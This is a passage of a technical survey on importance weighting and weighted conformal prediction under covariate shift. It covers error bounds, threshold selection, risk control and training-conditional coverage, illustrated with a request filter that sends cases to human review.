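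An empirical Bernstein bound uses the standard deviation σ̂ of the weighted errors in the sample:

$$\text{err}_Q\le\hat e_w+\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7B\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The table gives the resulting 95% upper bounds for the filter, assuming that the sample contains mistakes in exactly the expected proportions. The last row shows the bound that the same number of labels from Q would have given.

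| Upper bound on the deployed error rate | 2,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, weighted | 20.1% | 11.0% |
| Exact bound under P, multiplied by B | 11.8% | 10.0% |
| Bernstein with the second moment of w | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Exact bound from labels drawn from Q | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The last term of the empirical Bernstein bound guards against the small-sample problem. If a sample contains no technical mistakes, the estimate and σ̂ are both low, and only this term keeps the bound valid. With 100 labels, it adds 52 percentage points to the bound.

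All the weighted bounds in the table require a known B. The largest weight in the sample cannot replace B, because the inputs with the largest weights may be too rare under P to appear in the sample.

### Clipping the weights

When a few enormous weights inflate B, a common remedy is to clip them, replacing w(x) with min(w(x), c) for some cap c. This makes the estimate more stable, but it lowers its mean by

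$$\mathbb{E}_P[(w-c)^+Z]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[(w-c)^+],$$

where (w − c)⁺ is the part of the weight above the cap. The clipped estimate is therefore too low on average, which is the dangerous direction for an error rate. To keep a valid upper bound, the developer has to add the right-hand side back. Pournaderi points out that it depends only on the weights, so one can compute it, and choose c, before seeing any labels.

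Clipping is a poor choice for the filter. Capping the weights at 3 lowers the expected estimate from 3.7% to 2.2%, and the worst-case correction is 15 percentage points because technical requests make up 30% of the traffic.

Pournaderi gives an example where clipping works better. A subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source data and about 1% of the target, so w is about 21 for its members and just under 1 for everyone else. With a cap of 1, the correction is 1.0 percentage point. With 10,000 labels, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is 1.8 points without the cap and 0.1 with it, or 1.1 after adding the correction. With 100,000 labels, the uncapped term is under 0.2 points, and clipping no longer helps because the correction does not shrink as n grows.

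Cortes and colleagues also tried capping when training a classifier on weighted examples. Capping made no difference to their results until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then the results got worse. In the same experiment, replacing each weight with the average of the weights near it in size worked better than standard weighting. Kimura and Hino describe other ways to make the weights less extreme during training, such as raising them to a power between 0 and 1. These methods also introduce bias. With the square root of each weight, the filter's expected estimate would be 2.0%. The bias may be acceptable in training, where the aim is a good classifier, but a reported error rate would need to be corrected for it.

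### Choosing a threshold

So far the classifier has been fixed, but developers often want to use the labels to choose one of its settings. Suppose the filter gives each request a suspicion score and sends it to a human reviewer if the score exceeds a threshold λ. Raising λ saves reviewers' time but lets more unacceptable requests through unreviewed. The developer wants at most a fraction α of deployed requests to be both unacceptable and unreviewed.

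Picking the λ with the most convenient estimate would invalidate the bound, since the winner may owe its place to chance. Learn-then-test, a framework that treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to be tested, avoids this. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, extend it to covariate shift by weighting the losses. One version, as Pournaderi describes it, works as follows:

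1. Before looking at the labels, the developer fixes a list of thresholds, ordered from the most cautious to the least.
2. For each λ in turn, the developer computes the weighted losses w(xᵢ)Lᵢ(λ), where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on example i. By the identity, their mean under P is the risk under Q.
3. If an upper bound on that mean, such as the empirical Bernstein bound, is at most α, the threshold passes and the developer moves on to the next.
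4. At the first failure the developer stops and deploys the last threshold that passed.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the deployed threshold has a risk of at most α under Q. The developer can deploy a threshold whose true risk exceeds α only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The guarantee therefore holds however many thresholds are on the list. If the first threshold on the list fails, the developer has certified nothing and needs a fallback, such as reviewing every request.

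Almeida and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic fraud-detection task, where they limited false alarms, and on image classification, where they limited how often a prediction set missed the correct label. The method was consistently less conservative than rejection sampling, which randomly discards source examples so that the rest follow Q, so it missed less fraud and produced smaller prediction sets.

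If the risk does not change steadily along the list, testing in a fixed order can miss good thresholds because it stops at the first one that fails. We can instead test all the thresholds and divide δ among them, as *Certify or Refuse* (2026) does for classifiers that may decline to answer. With 100 thresholds, this increases the main term of the empirical Bernstein bound by about half.

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, address the same difficulty with a weaker, marginal guarantee. They start from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), whose method keeps the expected loss below α provided that the loss can only fall as λ rises. In object detection, for instance, this condition can fail, because a change of threshold may find more real objects and also add false detections. Without it, and for losses between 0 and 1, Aldirawi and colleagues prove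 that choosing among K thresholds with weighted losses can raise the expected loss above α by up to

$$B\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2K)}}\right),$$

plus a term that vanishes exponentially fast as n grows. The last threshold on the list must also be safe under Q by some margin, which the developer has to know in advance.

Their experiments cover only the unweighted method. On a standard set of photographs, the uncorrected rule exceeded its target loss in about 48% of random splits, and the corrected rule did so in about 1%. Under shift, the correction is B times as large. For the filter, with 100 thresholds and 10,000 labels, the correction is 10.7 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 1.1 million labels.

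## Weighted conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction requires the n + 1 scores to be exchangeable, which they are not when the new request comes from Q. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this by weighting each score in proportion to the density ratio of its input. The resulting prediction sets have coverage of at least 1 − α under Q, for any score and any number of calibration examples. Unlike the upper bounds from importance weighting, this result does not require a limit B on the weights.

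### Which example is the new one?

Take three labelled requests: A and B are ordinary, and C is technical. Two of them came from P and one from Q, but nobody recorded which. If P and Q were the same, each request would be the one from Q with probability 1/3. When they differ, the probability for A is

$$\frac{q(A)\,p(B)\,p(C)}{q(A)\,p(B)\,p(C)+p(A)\,q(B)\,p(C)+p(A)\,p(B)\,q(C)}=\frac{w(A)}{w(A)+w(B)+w(C)}.$$

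Dividing every term by p(A)p(B)p(C) gives the right-hand side. For the filter, the weights are 0.737, 0.737 and 6, so the request from Q is A with probability 10%, B with probability 10% and C with probability 80%. Each letter stands for an input and its label. Under covariate shift, the factor P(y | x) appears in both p and q and cancels, so the weight depends only on the input. Overlap ensures that the weight is finite.

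Tibshirani and colleagues call the general property weighted exchangeability. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ have it, with weight functions w₁, …, wₙ₊₁, if their joint density has the form

$$f(z_1,\dots,z_{n+1})=g(z_1,\dots,z_{n+1})\prod_{i=1}^{n+1}w_i(z_i),$$

where g takes the same value for every ordering of its arguments. If all the weight functions are 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. For n independent draws from P followed by one from Q, g is the product of the densities p(zᵢ), the first n weight functions are 1, and the last is w. The definition also allows dependent data, but finding the probabilities then generally means summing over every ordering of the n + 1 examples, which is infeasible for all but tiny samples. Under covariate shift the sum reduces to the simple ratio above.

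### The weighted threshold

For a new input x, the method gives calibration example i and the new example the shares

$$p_i(x)=\frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(X_j)+w(x)},\qquad p_{n+1}(x)=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(X_j)+w(x)}.$$

The threshold q̂(x) is the smallest value t for which the shares of the calibration scores that are at most t sum to at least 1 − α. As before, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at most the threshold. When all the weights are equal, each share is 1/(n + 1) and the rule is ordinary split conformal prediction.

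To prove coverage, suppose we know all n + 1 input-label pairs but not which one is new. The new score then equals the score of example i with probability pᵢ. Let q* be the smallest score for which the scores less than or equal to it have a total probability of at least 1 − α. The new score is therefore at most q* with probability at least 1 − α. Because this holds for every set of n + 1 pairs, it also holds on average over those sets.

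The developer can't compute q*, because one of the n + 1 scores, the new one, requires the missing label. The method replaces that score with infinity, which turns q* into q̂(x). If the new score is above q*, raising it to infinity doesn't change the threshold, so the new score is also above q̂(x). If the new score is at most q*, it is also at most q̂(x), because raising a score can never lower the threshold. The new score is therefore at most q̂(x) exactly when it is at most q*, so the guarantee for q* also holds for q̂(x).

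Suppose the filter's developer wants 90% coverage and has 500 calibration requests: 475 ordinary ones with a total weight of 350, and 25 technical ones with a total weight of 150. The unweighted threshold leaves 49 scores above it. If 15 of these belong to technical requests and 34 to ordinary ones, their total weight is 115 out of 500, so in deployment the sets would miss the correct label about 23% of the time. The weighted rule raises the threshold until the scores above it have a total weight of at most 44.6 for a new technical request, which leaves room for at most seven technical scores, or 49.3 for a new ordinary one, which leaves room for at most eight.

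Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same result for any shift whose density ratio the developer knows, including label shift. Under label shift, the weight depends on the label, so the method computes a separate threshold for each candidate label. In the wave of abuse that raised the unacceptable share from 2% to 20%, the new request would have a weight of 10 when testing the label "unacceptable" and 0.82 when testing "acceptable".

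### Knowing the ratio up to a constant

Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the shares. The developer therefore doesn't need the actual values 6 and 0.737, only the fact that the number of technical requests per ordinary one is 8.1 times as high in deployment as in calibration. The plain importance-weighted estimate does need the actual values, because doubling all the weights would double the estimated error rate.

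Tibshirani and colleagues describe a case where partial information is enough. One hospital wants prediction intervals for its patients based on another hospital's data. For privacy reasons, the first hospital discloses only the fraction of its patients who have some sensitive trait. If patients with the trait are otherwise alike at the two hospitals, and so are patients without it, the two hospitals' fractions determine w. If the second hospital does not know whether a new patient has the trait, it can use the larger of the two weights for that patient, because a larger w(x) never lowers the threshold.

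### When the threshold becomes infinite

An input that is very common under Q and very rare under P has a large share pₙ₊₁(x). If this share exceeds α, the calibration scores together have less than the required 1 − α, and no finite threshold reaches it. The set then contains every label. This happens when

$$w(x)>\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(X_i).$$

With 300 calibration examples of average weight 1 and α = 0.1, the limit on the new point's weight is 300/9, or about 33. *Posterior Conformal Prediction* (2024), which uses similar weights to make coverage more even across inputs, also requires the new point's share of the total weight to be below α for the interval to be finite.

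The filter's largest weight is 6, so for α = 10% a technical request gets a finite threshold once there are about 54 calibration examples. For α = 1% it takes about 594, so with 500 examples every technical request would get both labels. If the operator sends such cases to a person, 30% of the traffic would go to human review.

Sets that contain every label become common as the number of input variables grows. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the mean of each shifts by half a standard deviation. With 300 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is almost never infinite with one variable, but it is infinite for about 8% of deployed inputs with ten variables and for nearly all of them with a hundred. With a hundred variables, the coverage guarantee still holds, but only because nearly every set contains every label.

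An infinite threshold is a sensible response to a lack of relevant labels, but it can hide poor performance on other inputs. It produces a prediction set that contains every label, which always counts as correct. If half of the deployed inputs get such sets, overall coverage can be 90% even though coverage on the other half is only 80%. A developer who reports coverage should therefore also report how often the threshold was infinite.

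Large weights can also push coverage well above its target. Without ties, unweighted coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), but Tibshirani and colleagues note that the weighted method has no such limit in general, because one example may have a large share of the total weight. Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, removes the excess with a random number U between 0 and 1. Without ties, the set keeps a label if the weight of the calibration scores above the label's score, plus U × w(x), exceeds a fraction α of the total weight. Coverage is then exactly 1 − α, but some labels are kept or dropped by chance, even on inputs that would otherwise get every label.

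In *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) had conjectured a similar exactness for a method that outputs a whole probability distribution, and supported the conjecture with simulations. Li's proof implies their conjecture when the score is fixed in advance.

Li also shows that, among rules valid for every weighted-exchangeable distribution with the given w, the randomised rule gives the smallest sets on average under Q when it ranks labels by their true conditional probability, P(y | x). The density ratio affects the threshold but not this ranking. The common score for classifiers, one minus the model's probability, produces the same ranking if the model's probabilities are correct. If they are wrong, coverage is still exact, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

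### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on the airfoil data, which contain 1,503 records of real measurements. In each of 5,000 random splits, they used a quarter of the records to fit a linear regression, a quarter for calibration and half for testing. The regression predicted sound level from five variables, and the score was the absolute value of its error.

The experimenters created the shift by exponential tilting. They drew records from the test half with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(x₅ − x₁), where x₁ is the logarithm of the sound's frequency and x₅ is the logarithm of a thickness measured on the airfoil's upper side. This made records with low frequencies and large thicknesses more common. Because they chose the tilt, they knew w up to a constant.

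| Method, with a target of 90% | Test data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | Original | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true w | Shifted | 90.8% |

Weighting thus restored average coverage, as did weights estimated from unlabelled inputs (91.0%). However, coverage varied more from split to split than it did for the unweighted method on the original data. To find out why, the experimenters computed each split's effective sample size and reran the unweighted method on the original data with only that many calibration examples. The spread was then almost the same as with weighting. The extra variation was therefore what one would expect from fewer calibration examples and did not point to a further fault in the method.

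This agreement depends on which examples have the large weights. For the filter, the effective sample size would understate the spread, as it did with importance weighting, because technical requests have both the largest weights and many of the largest scores.

The weighted intervals were also longer than unweighted intervals computed from the same effective number of examples. Tibshirani and colleagues expected this, since they had fitted the regression to the source data and had not adapted it to the target. Weighting the scores corrects the coverage of a model's prediction sets but does not make the model more accurate under Q.

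### From coverage to classifier error

Coverage is a property of prediction sets, whereas a deployed classifier usually has to give one answer. One way to connect the two is to accept the classifier's answer only when the set contains a single label, and to send every other case to a person. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out the error rate of the accepted answers for two labels. An empty set always misses the correct label, a set with both labels never does, and a set with one label misses it when the accepted answer is wrong. Since the total probability of a miss is at most α,

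$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{one label})\ \le\ \frac{\alpha-\Pr(\text{empty})}{\Pr(\text{one label})}.$$

This inequality has been proved as an equality for a version of conformal prediction in which the prediction set misses the correct label with probability exactly α and each correct label is revealed before the next prediction. Under a known covariate shift, the inequality follows from the coverage of the weighted sets, with all probabilities taken under Q. It still holds with more than two labels, because misses by larger sets can only add to the total.

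The developer can estimate the probabilities on the right of this formula from unlabelled deployment traffic, by counting how many labels each set contains. Suppose α is 2%, and 0.5% of deployed requests get an empty set, 75% get one label and 24.5% get both. At most 1.5% of all requests then receive a wrong automatic answer, so the error rate among accepted answers is at most 2%. The remaining 25% of requests go to people. If only 20% of requests got one label and 0.5% still got an empty set, the bound on the error rate among accepted answers would be 7.5%.

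The share of cases a classifier can decide without human help depends on the data and the score. On a dataset of 1,055 chemicals labelled by whether they biodegrade, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues scored each label by the distance to the nearest example with that label. Whatever α they chose, at most about 40% of the prediction sets contained a single label, so people would have had to judge the remaining 60% or more. They also warn that the α in the formula needs adjusting when the calibration sample is fixed, which earlier papers had neglected.

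If the classifier must answer every request, coverage gives a much weaker bound on its error rate. Suppose it always outputs the label with the lowest score. When it is wrong, the set either misses the correct label or contains both labels, so the error rate is at most α plus the share of sets with both labels. In the example, this bound is 26.5%. Importance weighting is better for bounding such a classifier's error rate.

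*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) bounds the loss from accepted answers directly and allows any loss between 0 and 1. For each new input, its method computes a statistic E from the weighted calibration losses, such that the average under Q of E times the new loss is at most 1. If an operator accepts only answers with E ≥ 1/α, the accepted answers contribute an average loss of at most α per incoming request.

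### Weighted conformal risk control

Some mistakes are a matter of degree, as when a program that marks tumours in medical scans misses a tenth of a tumour or all of it. *Conformal Risk Control* uses a loss L(λ) in place of a yes-or-no measure of whether the prediction set missed the label. This loss must not increase as the setting λ becomes more cautious. For tumour marking, the loss is the fraction of tumour pixels that the program leaves out, and a larger λ makes the program mark more pixels.

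With losses between 0 and 1, the weighted rule for a new input x reuses the shares pᵢ(x) from the weighted threshold. It chooses λ̂(x), the smallest λ for which

$$p_{n+1}(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(x)\,L_i(\lambda)\ \le\ \alpha.$$

The first term uses the worst possible loss, 1, for the new input. If no λ satisfies the condition, the rule uses the most cautious λ, which must keep the loss at or below α on every input.

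The proof uses the same argument as before. Let λ′ be the setting that the rule would give if it used the true loss of the new example. Replacing that loss with 1 can only make the setting more conservative, so the loss at λ̂(x) is at most the loss at λ′. Given the n + 1 examples but not their order, λ′ is fixed, and the new example is example i with probability pᵢ. The expected loss at λ′ is therefore the weighted average of all n + 1 losses, which is at most α by the choice of λ′. Averaging over all possible sets of examples completes the proof. Coverage is the special case where the loss is 1 if the prediction set misses the correct label and 0 otherwise.

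Suppose the filter's loss is 1 when an unacceptable request gets through without review, and a larger λ sends more requests to reviewers. With 10,000 calibration examples, the allowance for a new technical request is 6/10,006, or 0.06 percentage points. With the same number of examples, the correction for losses that may rise and fall as λ increases was 10.7 points. Monotonicity accounts for much of the difference. It is often easy to arrange, as it is here, because sending more requests to reviewers cannot increase the number that get through without review.

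A separate λ for each request can be awkward in practice. If the developer knows w exactly, including its constant factor, and w is at most B, *Conformal Risk Control* gives a single λ for all inputs by applying the unweighted method to the losses w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ(λ), with B as the worst possible loss. For 10,000 examples, the allowance is again about 0.06 percentage points.

The experiments in *Conformal Risk Control* cover only unshifted data. In one, the task was to identify polyp pixels in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of them. With 1,000 calibration images, the missed fraction averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits therefore exceeded the target even without a shift.

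### One known target, on average

The weighted guarantee is marginal, like the unweighted one. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, point out that it includes no failure probability δ, so a given calibration sample may yield a threshold with risk above α. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi et al., 2026) studies the coverage obtained from a single calibration sample.

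Coverage is also an average over the inputs in Q. For example, the filter's sets could contain the correct label for 93% of ordinary requests and 83% of technical ones, which averages 90% when 30% of requests are technical. If the technical share then rose to 50%, coverage would fall to 88%, and new weights would be needed. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, 90% coverage on every individual input would protect against all covariate shifts, but no method can guarantee this in general without making the sets too large to be useful.

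When there are only a few kinds of input, the developer can calibrate each kind separately. Coverage then holds for any mix of those kinds, and the developer doesn't need to know w. However, this approach needs more labels than the weighted method. For α = 1%, a finite threshold for technical requests requires 99 technical calibration examples, which takes about 1,980 labels from P, compared with about 594 for the weighted method.

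The proof also requires a target distribution Q that is fixed independently of the calibration sample. If somebody chooses the deployed inputs after seeing the classifier or its threshold, the new example is no longer an independent draw from Q. Weighting also does not help when the change is not in the inputs. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a model that receives the same questions in calibration and deployment but gives different answers under pressure from its peers. Every question has weight 1, so the weighted method is identical to the unweighted one.

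Finally, the developer must know w, at least up to a constant. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a weaker result for when w is unknown, using weights that the developer fixes before seeing any data, such as larger weights for recent examples. Coverage then falls short of 1 − α by at most a weighted sum of distances, each measuring how much the joint distribution changes when a calibration example and the new one are swapped. The result explains why favoring recent examples might help, since their distances may well be smaller, but the developer usually can't calculate these distances and so has no coverage figure to rely on.

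## Guarantees for the calibration sample one actually has

Weighted conformal prediction gives only a marginal guarantee. A marginal guarantee of 90% would by itself allow prediction sets that always miss the correct label after one calibration sample in ten and never miss it after the other nine. In simulations with known weights, Pournaderi found that coverage fell below the target for about half of the calibration samples, usually by a little, as it does without a shift.

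Rare inputs with very large weights can make the shortfall much worse. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) describes a shift in which a tiny region of the inputs becomes common. If the region holds 0.001% of the source data and 10% of the target data, its inputs have a weight of about 10,000, and all others have a weight of 0.9. With 1,000 calibration examples, there is a 1% chance that one of them falls in the region. If one does, it carries 92% of the total weight, so its score alone sets the threshold for 90% coverage. If scores in the region are lower than anywhere else, the prediction sets then miss the correct label on every input outside the region, which is 90% of the target data.

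A training-conditional guarantee under shift limits the probability of such samples:

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration}}\Big(\Pr_Q\big(\text{the set misses the correct label}\big)\le\alpha\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Importance weighting already gives upper bounds of this form on a fixed classifier's error rate. Several methods give guarantees of this form for prediction sets.

### Calibrating at α/B

Like any error rate, the miss rate of a fixed threshold is at most B times as high under Q as under P. The developer can therefore ignore the weights and use the Clopper-Pearson bound to find a threshold with a miss rate of at most α/B under P. For the filter, with α = 10% and B = 6, the threshold can miss at most 1.67% of correct labels under P.

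This method allows for every miss falling on an input with the largest weight. If the filter's sets missed equally often on ordinary and technical requests, their miss rate in deployment would also be at most 1.67%, far below the 10% the developer was willing to accept, so the sets would be larger than necessary.

### Rejection sampling

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* gives a less wasteful method, which keeps each calibration example with probability w(x)/B and discards the rest. The probability of drawing x from P and keeping it is p(x)w(x)/B = q(x)/B, so the kept examples are independent draws from Q. The Clopper-Pearson bound applies to them directly. On average, n/B examples remain.

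From 10,000 labelled requests, the filter's developer would keep all 500 technical ones and about 1,167 of the 9,500 ordinary ones. Technical requests make up 30% of this smaller sample, as they do in deployment. The same method can bound the filter's own error rate. If mistakes occur in the expected proportions, the 1,667 kept requests include about 62 mistakes, and the exact 95% upper bound is 4.6%. The empirical Bernstein bound from all 10,000 weighted labels was 5.4%, so here discarding five-sixths of the data to use the exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound.

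When the weights are unknown, a version of the method needs only a lower and an upper limit on each one. To find these limits, the developer trains a detector to tell source inputs from target inputs and groups inputs into bins by the detector's output. Exact binomial intervals for the shares of source and target inputs in each bin then give limits on w. When testing a threshold, the method assumes the worst case within these limits by using the upper limit for every example whose correct label the set misses and the lower limit for every other example. Half of δ covers the chance that the limits are wrong, and the other half covers the chance of an unlucky calibration sample.

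The limits are valid only if the densities of P and Q are constant within each bin, up to a tolerance the developer must choose. In general, the number of bins needed to ensure this grows exponentially with the number of input variables. The experiments used ten bins and a tolerance of 0.001, and the paper acknowledges that there is no systematic way to choose either.

Most of the experiments used DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and six styles, such as sketches and infographics. The source data mixed all the styles, and each target dataset contained one. Others used ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 classes, as the source and artificially corrupted or adversarially altered copies as the target. The desired miss rate was 10%, with δ = 0.001% and 50,000 calibration images for DomainNet or 20,000 for ImageNet. The table gives the average miss rate over 100 trials, with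 the average number of labels per set in brackets.

| Method | Sketches | Infographics | Corrupted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.2% (13) | 36.3% (36) | 12.7% (9) |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 11.6% (19) | 11.4% (165) | 11.1% (67) |
| Calibrating at α/B | 2.0% (142) | 0% (345) | 0% (1,000) |
| Rejection sampling, single estimated weights | 9.7% (28) | 8.5% (203) | 0% (1,000) |
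| Rejection sampling, weight intervals | 7.8% (40) | 7.8% (216) | 6.1% (36) |

With intervals for the weights, the average miss rate stayed below 10% on every shift tested. Calibrating at α/B also kept it below 10%, but often only by including every label in the prediction set. The sets for infographics were large even with intervals, because the underlying classifier was wrong on 71% of those images.

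These results are limited evidence for the guarantee. A hundred trials are too few to show whether a failure probability is as low as 0.001%. Weighted conformal prediction would also have kept its average miss rate at or below 10% if its weights had been correct, so its failures suggest poor weights rather than unlucky calibration samples. The ImageNet results also depend on a learned representation that brings photographs and altered copies together and must preserve whatever affects the label.

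### Clipped weights

Wang and Goel limit the influence of large weights by estimating min(w, c), for a cap c, instead of estimating w and then clipping it. The weight lost to clipping is one minus the average clipped weight under P, which they estimate from unlabelled source data. They then run weighted conformal prediction with the target coverage raised by the lost weight plus 5ε, where ε is an allowance for estimation error.

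If the fitted family of functions contains the true ratio, coverage is at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ. It also exceeds 1 − α by at most twice the clipping loss plus 12ε, so the method cannot succeed merely by including every label. Neither result requires w to have an upper limit. In one example, the second moment of w is infinite, but the clipping loss is only 1/(4c), or one percentage point at a cap of c = 25.

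The number of labels required grows with the square of the cap. The constants in the proof imply about 35 million calibration labels for a cap of 5, ε = 1% and δ = 5%. Even with that many labels, the method raises the target coverage by five percentage points in addition to the clipping loss.

They also tested the method on wildlife-camera photographs of 182 species, calibrating on some locations and testing on others. Over 30 trials with a target of 80%, its coverage stayed closer to the target than that of the comparison methods. But with caps of 40 and 80, its coverage fell well short of the target, so the choice of cap matters in practice.

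### A single inequality

In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) proved a guarantee for the weighted threshold itself, which uses every calibration example. They bounded the error in the weighted distribution of scores at all thresholds at once. Their result includes a constant of unknown size, so a developer cannot use it to calculate a threshold.

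Pournaderi's later proof avoids this problem by using only one threshold. It raises the target coverage from 1 − α to 1 − α + γ and shows how large γ has to be.

1. Let q be the smallest threshold with coverage of at least 1 − α under Q. Nobody knows q, but it does not depend on the calibration sample.
2. Let τ̂ be the smallest threshold for which the calibration scores at or below it carry at least a share 1 − α + γ of the total weight.
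3. If the sets built with τ̂ have coverage below 1 − α, then τ̂ is below q. The scores below q must therefore carry at least a share 1 − α + γ of the weight.
4. Multiplying by the total weight turns this into a statement about a sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i\ge 0,\qquad U_i=w(X_i)\big(\mathbf 1\{S_i<q\}-(1-\alpha+\gamma)\big).$$

5. By the importance-weighting identity, each Uᵢ has mean Pr_Q(S < q) − (1 − α + γ). Since Pr_Q(S < q) is at most 1 − α, this mean is at most −γ.

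Under-coverage therefore requires the average of n independent terms to exceed its mean by at least γ. Each term lies in an interval of width B, so by Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most exp(−2nγ²/B²). Setting that bound equal to δ gives γ = B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The threshold that reserves some weight for the new example is never lower than τ̂, so the guarantee also holds for that threshold.

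### Why the largest weight is the wrong scale

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the Uᵢ. Bernstein's also uses their variance, which for small γ is at most about

$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]+(1-2\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[w\,\mathbf 1\{S\ge q\}\big].$$

The last expectation adds up the weights of the deployed examples that the sets miss, which make up a fraction α of Q. It is largest when these are the examples with the largest weights. Let T be the average of w over the α-fraction of Q where w is largest. The expectation is then at most αT, and the variance is at most

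$$\sigma^2=\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]+(1-2\alpha)\,\alpha T.$$

In large samples, the required γ is about √(2 ln(1/δ)σ²/n). When α is small, σ² is close to αT, so the sample is equivalent to about n/T examples from Q. A bound based on the maximum, B, would give n/B instead. Here B appears only in a term that shrinks faster as n grows.

The difference is large for the rare subgroup in Pournaderi's clipping example (0.05% of the source, about 1% of the target). Its members have a weight of 21, but they make up only a fifth of the 5% of Q with the largest weights. The other four-fifths have weights of about 1, so T is 5.2. With 20,000 calibration examples and α = δ = 5%, the developer has to raise the target coverage by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points using Bernstein's inequality and B alone.

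The filter gains much less from this refinement. Technical requests make up 30% of its deployed traffic, so they fill the entire top 10%, and T and B are both 6.

The next table shows roughly how many calibration labels each method needs to give a finite threshold when δ = 5%. The figures for rejection sampling assume that it keeps exactly n/B examples.

| Method | Rare subgroup (α = 5%, B = 21, T = 5.2) | Filter (α = 10%, B = T = 6) |
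|---|---|---|
| Weighted threshold, Hoeffding | 264,000 | 5,400 |
| Weighted threshold, Bernstein with B | 5,700 | 800 |
| Weighted threshold, Bernstein with T | 670 | 390 |
| Calibrating at α/B | 1,260 | 180 |
| Rejection sampling | 1,240 | 170 |

### The unavoidable cost of a shift

Some loss of precision is unavoidable however cleverly the developer uses the weights. Pournaderi proves that for any method that applies one threshold to all inputs, and for large enough n, there is a distribution of scores on which the coverage differs from 1 − α by at least

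$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt2}\sqrt{\frac{(1+\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P))\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

with probability at least 1/4. The proof constructs two score distributions that differ most on inputs with large weights. Such inputs are rare in the calibration data, so the data can barely distinguish the two distributions, yet they require different thresholds under Q.

This lower bound establishes how the required margin grows with the chi-squared divergence, but its constant is small. In the rare-subgroup example with 20,000 labels, the bound is only 0.03 percentage points, while the guarantee requires 0.9. The bound also does not rule out another method that avoids the margin associated with T. For the weighted threshold, σ² is the exact large-sample variance if the misses fall on the inputs with the largest weights.

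*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* shows that, in large samples, the error of the weighted score distribution shrinks like 1/√n if and only if the chi-squared divergence is finite, whether or not w is bounded. When the divergence is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly. For one class of heavy-tailed weights, it shrinks roughly like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many at the 1/√n rate.

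### Comparing the methods

Pournaderi compared the methods on simulated regression data with the same rare subgroup. The table shows how much wider each method's median prediction interval was than the weighted interval without a training-conditional guarantee, for α = δ = 5%. The weighted thresholds here use Bentkus's inequality, which reduced γ by about another 10% compared with Bernstein's.

| Method | 2,000 labels | 5,000 labels | 20,000 labels |
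|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating at α/B | 99% | 88% | 82% |
| Learn-then-test with weighted losses | 57% | 27% | 11% |
| Rejection sampling | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| Rejection sampling, clipped weights | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Weighted threshold | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Weighted threshold, clipped weights | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| No weights, target miss rate of 4% | 12% | 9% | 7% |

The last method works because the shift changes the probability of any event by at most about one percentage point, so if the miss rate is at most 4% under P, it is at most 5% under Q. With few labels, ignoring the weights and allowing for this difference was as good as any other method. With 20,000 labels, the weighted threshold gave the narrowest intervals.

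The order changed on four public datasets that Pournaderi resampled to create shifts with B between 7 and 58. Large weights were more common there, with T between about half and nine-tenths of B, and the calibration samples had at most a few thousand examples. Rejection sampling with clipped weights gave the narrowest intervals on all four. The weighted thresholds failed on at most 0.3% of calibration samples, although the guarantee allowed 5%, so part of their extra width came from being more reliable than the developer required.

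Rejection sampling has a different drawback. Its result depends on which examples it happens to keep. Pournaderi ran it 300 times on one calibration sample of 5,000 from the rare-subgroup example, and coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%. The guarantee is for a single run, so it no longer holds if a developer repeats the procedure and picks the narrowest sets.

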